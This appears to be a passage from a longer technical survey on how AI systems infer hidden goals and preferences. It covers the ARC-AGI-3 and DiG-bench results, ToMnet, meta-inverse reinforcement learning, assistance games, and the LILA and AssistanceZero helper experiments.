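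The best-known test is *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in its 2026 paper of the same name. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. It gets no instructions or stated objective, so it must work out how the game works and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so trying everything lowers it. People could solve every game, while in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

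ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong theory. This looks very much like a prior from training that was too strong for the evidence. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level while believing that a click teleported its character, when the game required it to match shapes and push them. The win seemed to confirm the wrong theory, and the model never recovered on level two. So even a clear signal of success doesn't identify the rule if a wrong theory would have led to the same success.

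Scores then rose quickly, partly because the models improved and partly because testers let them remember more. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain from keeping the reasoning and compressing older material to make room. As with AdA, an agent that learns in its memory can't learn much if that memory is repeatedly erased.

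In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent with the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. The model had turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state.

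The current leaders have all but solved the benchmark on their best listed scores. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The figures for the standard harness are lower, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Listed by ARC Prize | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
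| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Smaller systems can do well too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that runs on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It tests hypotheses with short bursts of actions and records the results in a file, keeping confirmed rules separate from rejected ones. Its weights are not trained on the test games, so it has to keep everything it learns about them in its context or files.

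It is harder to judge how far this skill extends beyond one style of game. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on very many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one such puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour codes, although the prompt never mentioned them. A model trained on many similar puzzles has much less to infer.

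*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 new text games whose rules and goals are both hidden. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt. Opus 5, the strongest model tested on all 70, beat 50. The tests ended in August, before GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 came out, so today's best models may well do better. Success on ARC-AGI-3 didn't guarantee success on *DiG-bench*. Prime Agent, a system built around Opus 5, had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better than plain Opus 5 on the 20 hardest text games.

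Battleday and colleagues also ran a version of the most informative experiment from Alchemy. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games unaided, and 69 when they told it the rules and the winning condition but no strategy. Like the Alchemy agent, it struggled to infer the hidden structure but could play well once it was given that structure.

### The reward that an observer doesn't get

In all these games, the agent gets some sign of success while it explores. AdA receives its latest reward as an input at every step. A marker on each Alchemy stone shows what the stone is worth. Even in ARC-AGI-3, which has no stated goal, the player moves to a new level after a win.

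An observer of Ana's walks home gets nothing of the kind, and the formulas show how much this changes. For an agent exploring an unknown task $w$, Humplik and colleagues derive the posterior

$$p(w \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(w) \prod_t P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, w).$$

The evidence is how the world responds to each action, including the reward $r_t$. The agent's choice of action gives it no information about the task, because the agent didn't know the task when it chose. Ana, by contrast, knows something about what she wants, so her choices are evidence, and Ramachandran and Amir's formula multiplies together the probabilities of those choices. But her reward never appears in the data, so if she takes the park and would have been happier on the high street, the observer doesn't see a lower score. Without seeing any reward, the observer can still predict her next turn and check which way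 she goes.

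## Learning to predict unfamiliar agents by watching them

An observer can learn to predict an agent's next step without anyone labeling data, because the step the agent actually takes is the right answer. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer this way in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They called it the ToMnet, after *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. The ToMnet learns how agents choose by watching many of them, instead of using a hand-written formula.

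### How the ToMnet works

In each round of training, the ToMnet receives some of one simulated agent's past episodes, each in a different maze, and perhaps the first few steps of a current episode in a new maze. It then predicts what the agent will do next. Its input never includes the agent's reward function or policy, but it does show the whole maze, including parts the agent can't see.

It has three parts:

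- The **character network** turns each past episode into a short list of numbers. The sum of these lists describes what the agent is generally like.
- The **mental-state network** reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and summarises the agent's present state of mind.
- The **prediction network** takes both summaries and the current state, and gives a probability for each possible next action. It also predicts which objects the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

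Write $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ for the past episodes and $\tau_{<t}$ for the current one so far. Then

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{<t}, e_{\text{char}}), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}).$$

The training loss is again log loss, so the best possible ToMnet is Bayesian. Its prior is in the network's weights, and the character summary serves as the posterior for one agent. After training, the ToMnet can predict almost instantly, without the repeated planning that Bayesian IRL needs.

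### What happens with the wrong population

All the tests used mazes of 11 by 11 squares, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. The simplest agents had no goals, and each chose among the five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven they tend to be. Nearly every agent repeats one action when $\alpha = 0.01$, while most mix their actions when $\alpha = 3$. The researchers called each setting a *species* and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each.

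The Bayesian answer is simple here. After $N$ observed actions, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, the probability that the agent takes $a$ next is

$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

If an agent moves left once, the probability that it moves left again is $1.01/1.05$, or 0.96, for the repetitive species and $4/16$, or 0.25, for the mixed species. Each trained ToMnet came close to the Bayesian predictions for the species it was trained on.

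The observers predicted less accurately when tested on a different species from the one they were trained on, as the formula implies. After seeing one move to the left, an observer trained on repetitive agents gives the other four actions a combined probability of only 4 per cent, but an agent from the mixed species takes one of them 75 per cent of the time on average. An observer trained on the mixed species makes the opposite mistake with repetitive agents, and takes longer to correct it. After seeing ten moves left in a row, it should still give only a 52 per cent chance of another.

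When the researchers trained one ToMnet on both species, it learned to adjust its predictions to the species it was watching. Designers can therefore fix this kind of error by adding the missing species to the training population, but only if they know it's missing.

### Agents that want something

The next agents each had a reward function over four coloured objects, usually with one clear favourite. They lost 0.01 for every step and 0.05 for walking into a wall, and they planned perfectly. The ToMnet was given one move from each of up to ten past mazes and predicted the agent's behaviour in a new one. Rabinowitz and colleagues found it about as accurate as Bayesian IRL. They expected the ToMnet to need more training data than Bayesian IRL when agents really are noisy planners, because Bayesian IRL already assumes they are. But the ToMnet can also handle populations that don't fit that assumption.

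The ToMnet's predictions depended on an agent's circumstances as well as its preferences. In one maze, walls shut the agent in with a blue object. The ToMnet had inferred that the agent preferred pink, but it correctly predicted that the agent would take the blue object, because doing so ended the episode and avoided further penalties. In another test, the researchers gave a fifth of the agents a penalty of 0.5 per step, so these agents generally took the nearest object. When an agent had made a long trip to an orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. But if the agent had taken a nearby green object, the ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was close. Likewise, Ana's walk through the park is better evidence that she likes the park if it is the long way home.

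Rabinowitz and colleagues then studied agents that were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to reach a star and then take a favourite object. One species was blind to the maze, a second saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around it but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. The researchers trained the ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. Each set of 120 came from only 30 distinct networks, because they made four agents from each network by switching the colours it saw.

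| Version of the ToMnet | Average log loss on new agents' actions |
|---|---|
| No character or mental-state network | 1.12 |
| Mental-state network only | 0.98 |
| Character network only | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.73 |
| Both, with another agent's character summary | 1.69 |

An observer that always gave the true action a probability of about 0.48 would have a loss of 0.73. Guessing evenly among five actions gives a loss of 1.61, so using the wrong agent's character summary is worse than guessing. On new episodes from the agents it had trained on, the full ToMnet's loss was 0.72, almost the same as on new agents. It therefore generalised very well to new individuals, though all of them belonged to species it had trained on.

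Its character summaries also revealed a pattern that the researchers hadn't noticed. The summaries divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups, one following walls on the left and the other on the right.

The blind agents also had favourite objects, but they couldn't see where those objects were, so their movements gave no sign of which one they preferred. No amount of training would remove this limit. For these agents, the part of the character summary that normally represents the favourite object stayed at the prior.

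### Acting on false beliefs

If the park closes while Ana is at work, she may still set off towards it in the evening. An observer that knows about the closure has to predict her route from what she believes, or it will expect her to take the high street. Psychologists test this ability in children with the Sally-Anne test, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look for it.

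Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the false-belief test for the maze. An agent saw its favourite blue object, then had to walk away to reach the star. When it got there, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the star was near enough for the agent to see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent behaved as though nothing had changed. The ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted both patterns. Its predictions were slightly imprecise about how far the agents could see, and somewhat overestimated how much distant changes affected them.

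Surprisingly, the observer gave much the same predictions even when its training had included no swaps. Ordinary episodes probably contained enough evidence, since agents with a small field of view always act on what they have seen rather than on the whole maze. This is a good sign for training on many agents, because the observer handled a situation that its training did not contain. However, the agents were still of a familiar kind, and they had trained in mazes where swaps happened.

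The researchers also trained a ToMnet to state an agent's beliefs directly. They got the correct answers for this training by teaching the agents to report where they thought each object was. They doubted that the method would scale as it stood, because people's beliefs aren't available in this form.

### Getting a reward function out

The ToMnet outputs predictions, whereas *meta-IRL*, which also trains on many tasks, outputs a reward function that another system can pursue. Meta-IRL addresses a practical difficulty with ordinary IRL. If a robot sees two demonstrations of someone fetching a cup, and its reward function is a large neural network that reads images, very many reward functions will fit the demonstrations. The goal might be the cup, the table beneath it or the lamp beside it. Experience with other household tasks could make the cup the more plausible guess.

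*Generalize and Guide* (2026) describes meta-learning as the most common approach to IRL from few demonstrations and divides it into two families. One learns a good starting point for the reward function, and the other infers a hidden variable that represents the task.

**A good starting point.** Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the first route. They assumed that the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, $p_\phi(\tau) = \exp(R_\phi(\tau))/Z$, which is the Boltzmann-rational idea applied to complete trajectories. The loss for a set of demonstrations is then $L(\phi) = -\log p_\phi(\tau)$, averaged over the set. For each training task $i$, they split the demonstrations into two sets, $A$ and $B$, and solved

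$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^B(\phi_i), \qquad \text{where } \phi_i = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_i^A(\theta).$$

A small step of size $\eta$ adjusts the shared starting point $\theta$ to fit set $A$. The result, $\phi_i$, is then tested on set $B$, which the adjustment didn't use. Training moves $\theta$ to where such adjustments give the best results on set $B$. The starting point acts roughly as a prior, because a few small steps can't move the reward function very far from it.

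Xu and colleagues first tested this on maps seen from above. The agent had to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two and prefer some kinds of ground to others. They gave the method a few demonstrations on one map, then rearranged the objects and checked whether the inferred reward still led to good routes. With few demonstrations, the method did clearly better than the alternatives, even with new objects. Learning each reward from scratch matched it at around 20 demonstrations.

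The second test used simulated houses, viewed in the first person. There were 1,413 tasks, of which 1,004 were for training. Some asked the agent to go to a place or object, and harder ones asked it to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. With five demonstrations per task, the success rates on new tasks were:

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going somewhere, familiar houses | Going somewhere, new houses |
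|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 0.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |

Ordinary pre-training, which used the same earlier tasks to learn one reward function that fit them all on average, did worse than no pre-training. So experience of other tasks helped only when the training optimized for quick adaptation. Even then, the gain was small on the easier tasks, where IRL from scratch already did well.

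**A hidden context variable.** Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, took the second route. They wrote the reward as $f_\theta(s, a, m)$, where the context variable $m$ stands for whatever differs between tasks, such as where the goal is. A second network, $q_\psi(m \mid \tau)$, guesses $m$ from a single demonstration $\tau$, and that guess selects the reward function. Nobody tells the system which training demonstrations belong to the same task. The objective is

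$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau \mid m)\bigr)\Bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{m,\,\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid m)}\bigl[\log q_\psi(m \mid \tau)\bigr].$$

Here $p_E$ is the experts' behaviour and $p_\theta$ is the behaviour that the learned reward would produce, again under an exponential model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, so the first term favours a reward that explains the demonstrations. The second term favours a reward that produces behaviour from which $m$ can be recovered. Without it, the reward network could ignore $m$ and produce one average reward for every task.

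Yu and colleagues compared this with methods that infer a context variable but use it to copy the expert's policy. The two approaches did about equally well as long as the environment stayed the same. For example, when the task was to guide a point through a maze to a new goal, their policy scored −7.4, the best imitator −6.7 and the expert −5.2, while random movement scored −51.4.

They then changed the world after the demonstration. In the maze, they moved a barrier from one side to the other, so that the demonstrated route no longer worked. In another task, they shortened and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk in a given direction. Higher scores are better:

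| Method | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a context variable | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Yu and colleagues' policy, reused unchanged | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, trained on a reward inferred without context | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, trained on Yu and colleagues' inferred reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The second and fourth rows come from the same system and the same demonstration. The policy kept steering the ant towards the gap that was no longer there, but the inferred reward still favoured reaching the goal, so an agent could practise with it until it found another way. This is about the clearest evidence in this literature that a reward function carries over to situations where copied behaviour fails. The ant still got less than half the expert's score, so the inferred reward was far from perfect.

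### Predictions or rewards?

Despite Yu and colleagues' result, predictors can cope with kinds of change that their training included. The ToMnet predicted routes through mazes it had never seen because the walls had varied throughout its training, whereas the imitators had trained only with the barrier on one side. A reward function is most useful when the world changes in a way that training left out, provided that somebody can plan or practise in the changed world.

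The larger difference concerns agents that make mistakes. Suppose Ana always walks through the park when she's paying attention, but every other evening she is on the phone and follows the crowd down the high street. A predictor trained on walkers like her can forecast her route correctly on both kinds of evening. Correct forecasts don't require working out whether she follows the crowd by mistake or because she prefers company while she talks.

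A method that outputs a reward function does have to specify how much Ana values each route. If it uses the Boltzmann-rational model and ignores the phone, it will infer from five walks each way that she values them equally. If it treats being on the phone as part of the state, it will infer that she prefers the high street during calls. Neither answer allows for the possibility that she would rather be in the park every evening. Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both built an exponential model of choice into their objectives and used demonstrations that largely fitted it, so their experiments provide little evidence about people like Ana.

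An assistant meant to improve on Ana's choices still needs something like a reward, and the ToMnet's character summaries may not provide one. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited each summary to two numbers, the agents separated neatly by favourite object. But those agents planned perfectly and differed only in what they liked, so any difference in behaviour had to come from taste. If agents also differed in the mistakes they made, a summary could mix tastes with mistakes and still be good enough for prediction.

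### Successors and new kinds of agent

Later work has extended both approaches. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the ToMnet to teams, using one model to predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) infers a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked, choosing from a fixed list that includes picking up an onion. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies Yu and colleagues' approach to large populations, where an agent's reward can depend on what the population is doing. It defines success as performing well on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it does not address new kinds of agent.

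In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried to make a predictor output explicit estimates of an agent's beliefs and desires. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The model estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places the pedestrian believes are open, then has to predict the destination from those estimates and the route so far. During training, the simulator supplies the correct preferences and beliefs.

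The model was trained on 15 pedestrians and then tested on 15 others with new preferences. Halfway along a route, it predicted the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time for familiar pedestrians and 36.1 per cent for new ones, where guessing would give about 4 per cent. It could also handle combinations of false beliefs that weren't in its training data. With the whole route visible, it scored 55.9 per cent on new pedestrians with new combinations, against 44.9 per cent for a similar model that didn't have to infer explicit beliefs and desires. But every pedestrian chose a destination by the same procedure and took a nearly shortest path to it, so the test varied preferences and false beliefs but not how pedestrians planned.

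Explicit estimates let researchers ask what a pedestrian would do if it wanted or believed something else. Replacing the estimated preferences with a single category, such as food, raised the predicted probability of going somewhere in that category by about 34 percentage points. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only about 2 points. In this simulation, removing the belief part of the model changed its accuracy by less than one point, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that an observer has understood why someone acts.

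Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, went furthest in dropping the assumed planner. They trained a network on pairs of behaviour and known reward. From a set of trajectories $\tau$, it predicts the reward in any state $s$ by solving

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(g(s, f(\tau)) - r(s)\bigr)^2\bigr].$$

The answer that minimises expected squared error is the average reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an uncertain agent should optimise this same average, which is also very close to the first half of the 2022 proposal's score.

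The method works with behaviour on which ordinary IRL would fail. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it, but the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, against 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Imitation methods made no progress. In a simpler task, some demonstrators reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The network learned to correct for these errors as long as they were consistent. Most of its failures came from gaps in the training data. Where the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might try, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

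Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method approaches the Bayesian optimum, if behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training. When the distributions differ, the method can infer the wrong goal. For example, if a network had trained only on the mirrored demonstrators and a person then reached straight for a cup, the network would send the robot to the opposite side of the table.

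## Learning to help someone whose goal is hidden

The observers described so far had no effect on the agents they watched. An assistant acts in the same world as the person it is trying to understand, often before it knows what she wants. It can therefore learn in ways a pure observer can't, such as asking her, but it can also do damage if it guesses wrong.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described the problem as a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. At the start, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not her goal. They take turns, and the assistant can do nothing on its turn. The person follows a fixed policy, which needn't be a good one, and doesn't adapt to the assistant.

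Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can change her behaviour because the assistant is there. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It begins with a draw of a starting state $s$ and an aim $\theta$ from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, she takes an action $a^H$, the assistant takes an action $a^R$, and both earn the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Her policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, whereas the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what has happened so far. The best pair of policies maximises

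$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Bigr].$$

In an assistance game, the robot shares the person's reward without copying it, so if she wants coffee, the robot's aim is for her to get it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people's behaviour often shows that they want coffee, but nobody wants a robot that learns to want coffee itself.

### Why watching, asking and waiting pay

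The assistant has a reason to learn about the person only because it can then help her better. Suppose it has snowed, and the assistant has time to clear one of Ana's two routes home. Clearing the route she prefers raises her utility by 2. Clearing the other lowers it by 2, because the snow ends up on the route she wanted. The assistant assigns equal probability to the two preferences. Waiting to see her first turn lowers her utility by 0.2, since she has to stand in the cold while the assistant works, and asking lowers it by 0.5, because it interrupts her phone call. As before, Ana's first turn matches her preference 88 per cent of the time.

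| What the assistant does | Expected value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Clears a route at once | $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ |
| Watches her first turn, then clears that route | $0.88 \times 2 - 0.12 \times 2 - 0.2 = 1.32$ |
| Asks her, then clears the route she names | $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ |

Here the assistant should ask. If asking reduced the value to Ana by 1 instead, the assistant should watch. If it were already 90 per cent sure that she prefers the park, clearing the park path at once would be worth 1.6, so it should do that. The same calculation covers all three cases, so designers don't have to program in curiosity or caution separately. But the answer depends on the 88 per cent figure, which comes from a model of how Ana chooses.

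The assistant may also have to act while it is still unsure of the goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways to do this in a game of doors, keys and gems. One assistant draws a goal at random from its posterior and follows the best plan for that goal. The other takes the action that is best on average, weighting each goal by its probability. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would make another goal unreachable, the averaging assistant keeps both within reach. It does worse than the random assistant when its posterior is badly wrong, because it confidently helps with the wrong goal, while the random assistant sometimes draws the right one.

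*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a formal reason to keep options open. In its version of the game, the assistant learns the true reward function after a delay. Until then, its best strategy balances earning reward under its current estimate with staying able to pursue a range of other reward functions. However, *MindZero* (2026), which tests helpers on a block-assembly task, notes that an assistant that infers the goal late has little time left to help, while one that guesses wrong early helps towards the wrong goal and has to change course later.

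The amount of computation these calculations need grows quickly. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems of this kind. The proof uses cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

They found that the problem is much easier when the assistant offers to help with the person's next action and she ignores any offer that is no use to her. A simple rule that doesn't plan ahead then works nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. On average, the number of chances to help that it misses is no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. With eight equally likely goals, it misses at most three chances on average.

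Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant, like the agent in Humplik and colleagues' hidden tasks, needs to keep only the current state and its posterior over the person's goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed for an exact solution by a further exponential factor and drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

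### People who teach

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from her has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

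Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do this infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

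In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$ (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). If she were acting alone, she would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is acting alone still helps her here but draws the wrong conclusion about her tastes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid to show it where the reward is. A demonstrator who cared only about her own score went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A demonstrator who was teaching visited both good areas, and the robot then performed much better on its own. People who know that an assistant is watching will sometimes teach it, so the simulated people in a training population should sometimes teach too.

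### LILA: training the assistant and the person together

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the 2022 proposal. It trained two neural networks together in a framework called LILA. One network, the *principal*, stood in for a person and knew the goal. The other was the assistant. They moved around a 5-by-5 grid that held ten objects of two kinds. Each object collected gave both networks a reward of 1 if it was the target kind and −1 if it was not. Each game lasted ten steps, and the target changed from game to game.

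Only the principal was told the target. The assistant saw no rewards during a game, so it had to infer the target from the principal's movements. The two had no channel for messages, because the researchers hoped that purely physical signals would make sense to people. They also ran a version in which each of the principal's moves cost 0.4, which gave it a reason to leave the work to the assistant. These are the average joint rewards on new tasks:

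| Assistant | Principal moves freely | Each move by the principal costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Infers the target, with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Infers the target, without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| None, principal works alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The assistant with memory came fairly close to one that knew the target from the start, earning 3.2 of the 3.6 points when the principal was penalised for moving. Memory mattered because the evidence was spread over several steps. When the principal could move without penalty, the assistant without memory moved in 80 per cent of steps but never collected anything.

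The helper could also learn from inaction. *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) describes a simpler version of the experiment, in which objects appeared one at a time at the ends of a row. The principal collected the first object if it was good and stayed where it was if the object was bad, in which case the helper concluded that the other kind was good. The principal earned 9.29 points out of about 10 with the helper and 5.99 alone.

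The assistant learned to ask questions under more specific conditions. Woodward and colleagues let each agent see only one square around itself, put a single object on a small L-shaped grid and told the assistant the target in half of the games. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1 for the principal, so giving information that the assistant might already have was wasteful. When the assistant didn't know the target, it learned to ask by stepping into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one step closer only if the assistant should collect it. Nobody had programmed this exchange. But there were only eight possible games, and all of them appeared in training, so the result doesn't show that asking carries over to new situations.

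The researchers then replaced the principal with people. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a modest but statistically significant gain. The assistants had scored 4.6 with the principals they trained with.

Nearly all of this gap came from mistaken inferences. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the other games, people and assistants averaged 4.7, so the assistants could work well with people once they had correctly inferred what to collect.

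Training with one principal explains the mistakes. The assistant learns what each movement means from that principal alone, while the principal learns to be understood by that assistant, so they can settle on any code that works for the two of them. Suppose the principal has learned to step left first in 95 per cent of games about lemons and 5 per cent of games about plums. After one step to the left, the assistant will be 95 per cent sure that the goal is lemons, even if it is now helping a person who stepped left because the nearest plum was there.

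The inference is correct for the partner the assistant trained with. Woodward and colleagues saw signs of such private habits in a version where the agents could see only adjacent squares. A pair tended to begin every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. The researchers suggested training with a population of partners, which would make a habit peculiar to one partner much weaker evidence.

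A private code can't develop if the agent being helped doesn't know about the helper. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained four types of agent to reach different goals in small mazes, and only then trained a helper that could open a shortcut in a wall for a small penalty. Before helping, it watched the first four steps of four earlier episodes by the same agent. The average return was −4.82 for a helper that hadn't watched, −4.66 for one that had, and −4.48 for one that was given the goal.

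The helper's internal summaries of the agents fell into clusters by goal, although its only training signal was whether its help had worked. Learning first to predict the agents' next actions raised its score to −4.59, the same score it got when trained to name their goals. Predicting actions therefore helped as much as being told the goals, but these agents took the shortest route and differed only in their goals, and nobody tested the helper on a fifth type of agent.

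### AssistanceZero: helping people build houses

These games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* used the building game Minecraft, where the goal was to build a particular house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the builder could see a plan of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly earned the pair 1 point, and doing so incorrectly lost them 1. The houses came from a collection that people had made, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses left out of training.

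During training, the builder was a *human model*, a simulated person. Its policy was fixed, so it couldn't develop a private code with the assistant, as LILA's principal had. The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using a network that had memory, but the assistant didn't help the builder at all.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human model's building actions | Share of the house finished |
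|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| Standard PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| Best version of PPO | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

PPO had to learn both what the builder wanted and how to help from a single, very noisy score. If a block has a 60 per cent chance of being right, placing it is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, but any one attempt earns either 1 or −1. The assistant would need roughly a hundred similar attempts to tell this average reliably from zero, and more once the points that the builder gains and loses at the same time are included. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so the clearest pattern in the score is that placing blocks loses points, and PPO learned to stop building.

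AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. One part of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each position. As with Humplik and colleagues' belief network, training scores this prediction against the right answer. Another part predicts the builder's next action. The assistant then uses both predictions to plan, with the kind of search that AlphaZero used for chess and Go. It simulates different sequences of actions and estimates their reward by averaging over possible goals:

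$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $h'$ adds the actions that the assistant is considering. With this formula, the assistant can calculate that a block with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth placing, without needing a hundred attempts to learn this. It can also calculate that placing a block with a 40 per cent chance is worth −0.2, so it is better to wait until it has observed more.

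Adding goal prediction to PPO as a side task didn't help, and the versions with memory still built less than 1 per cent of the house. In Alchemy, by contrast, a side task of naming the hidden chemistry helped make agents nearly ideal players. The Minecraft assistant needed a search procedure that used the prediction to choose its actions. It needed the search mainly during training, since the finished network built just as much of the house when the researchers turned the search off. AssistanceZero built nothing useful without memory.

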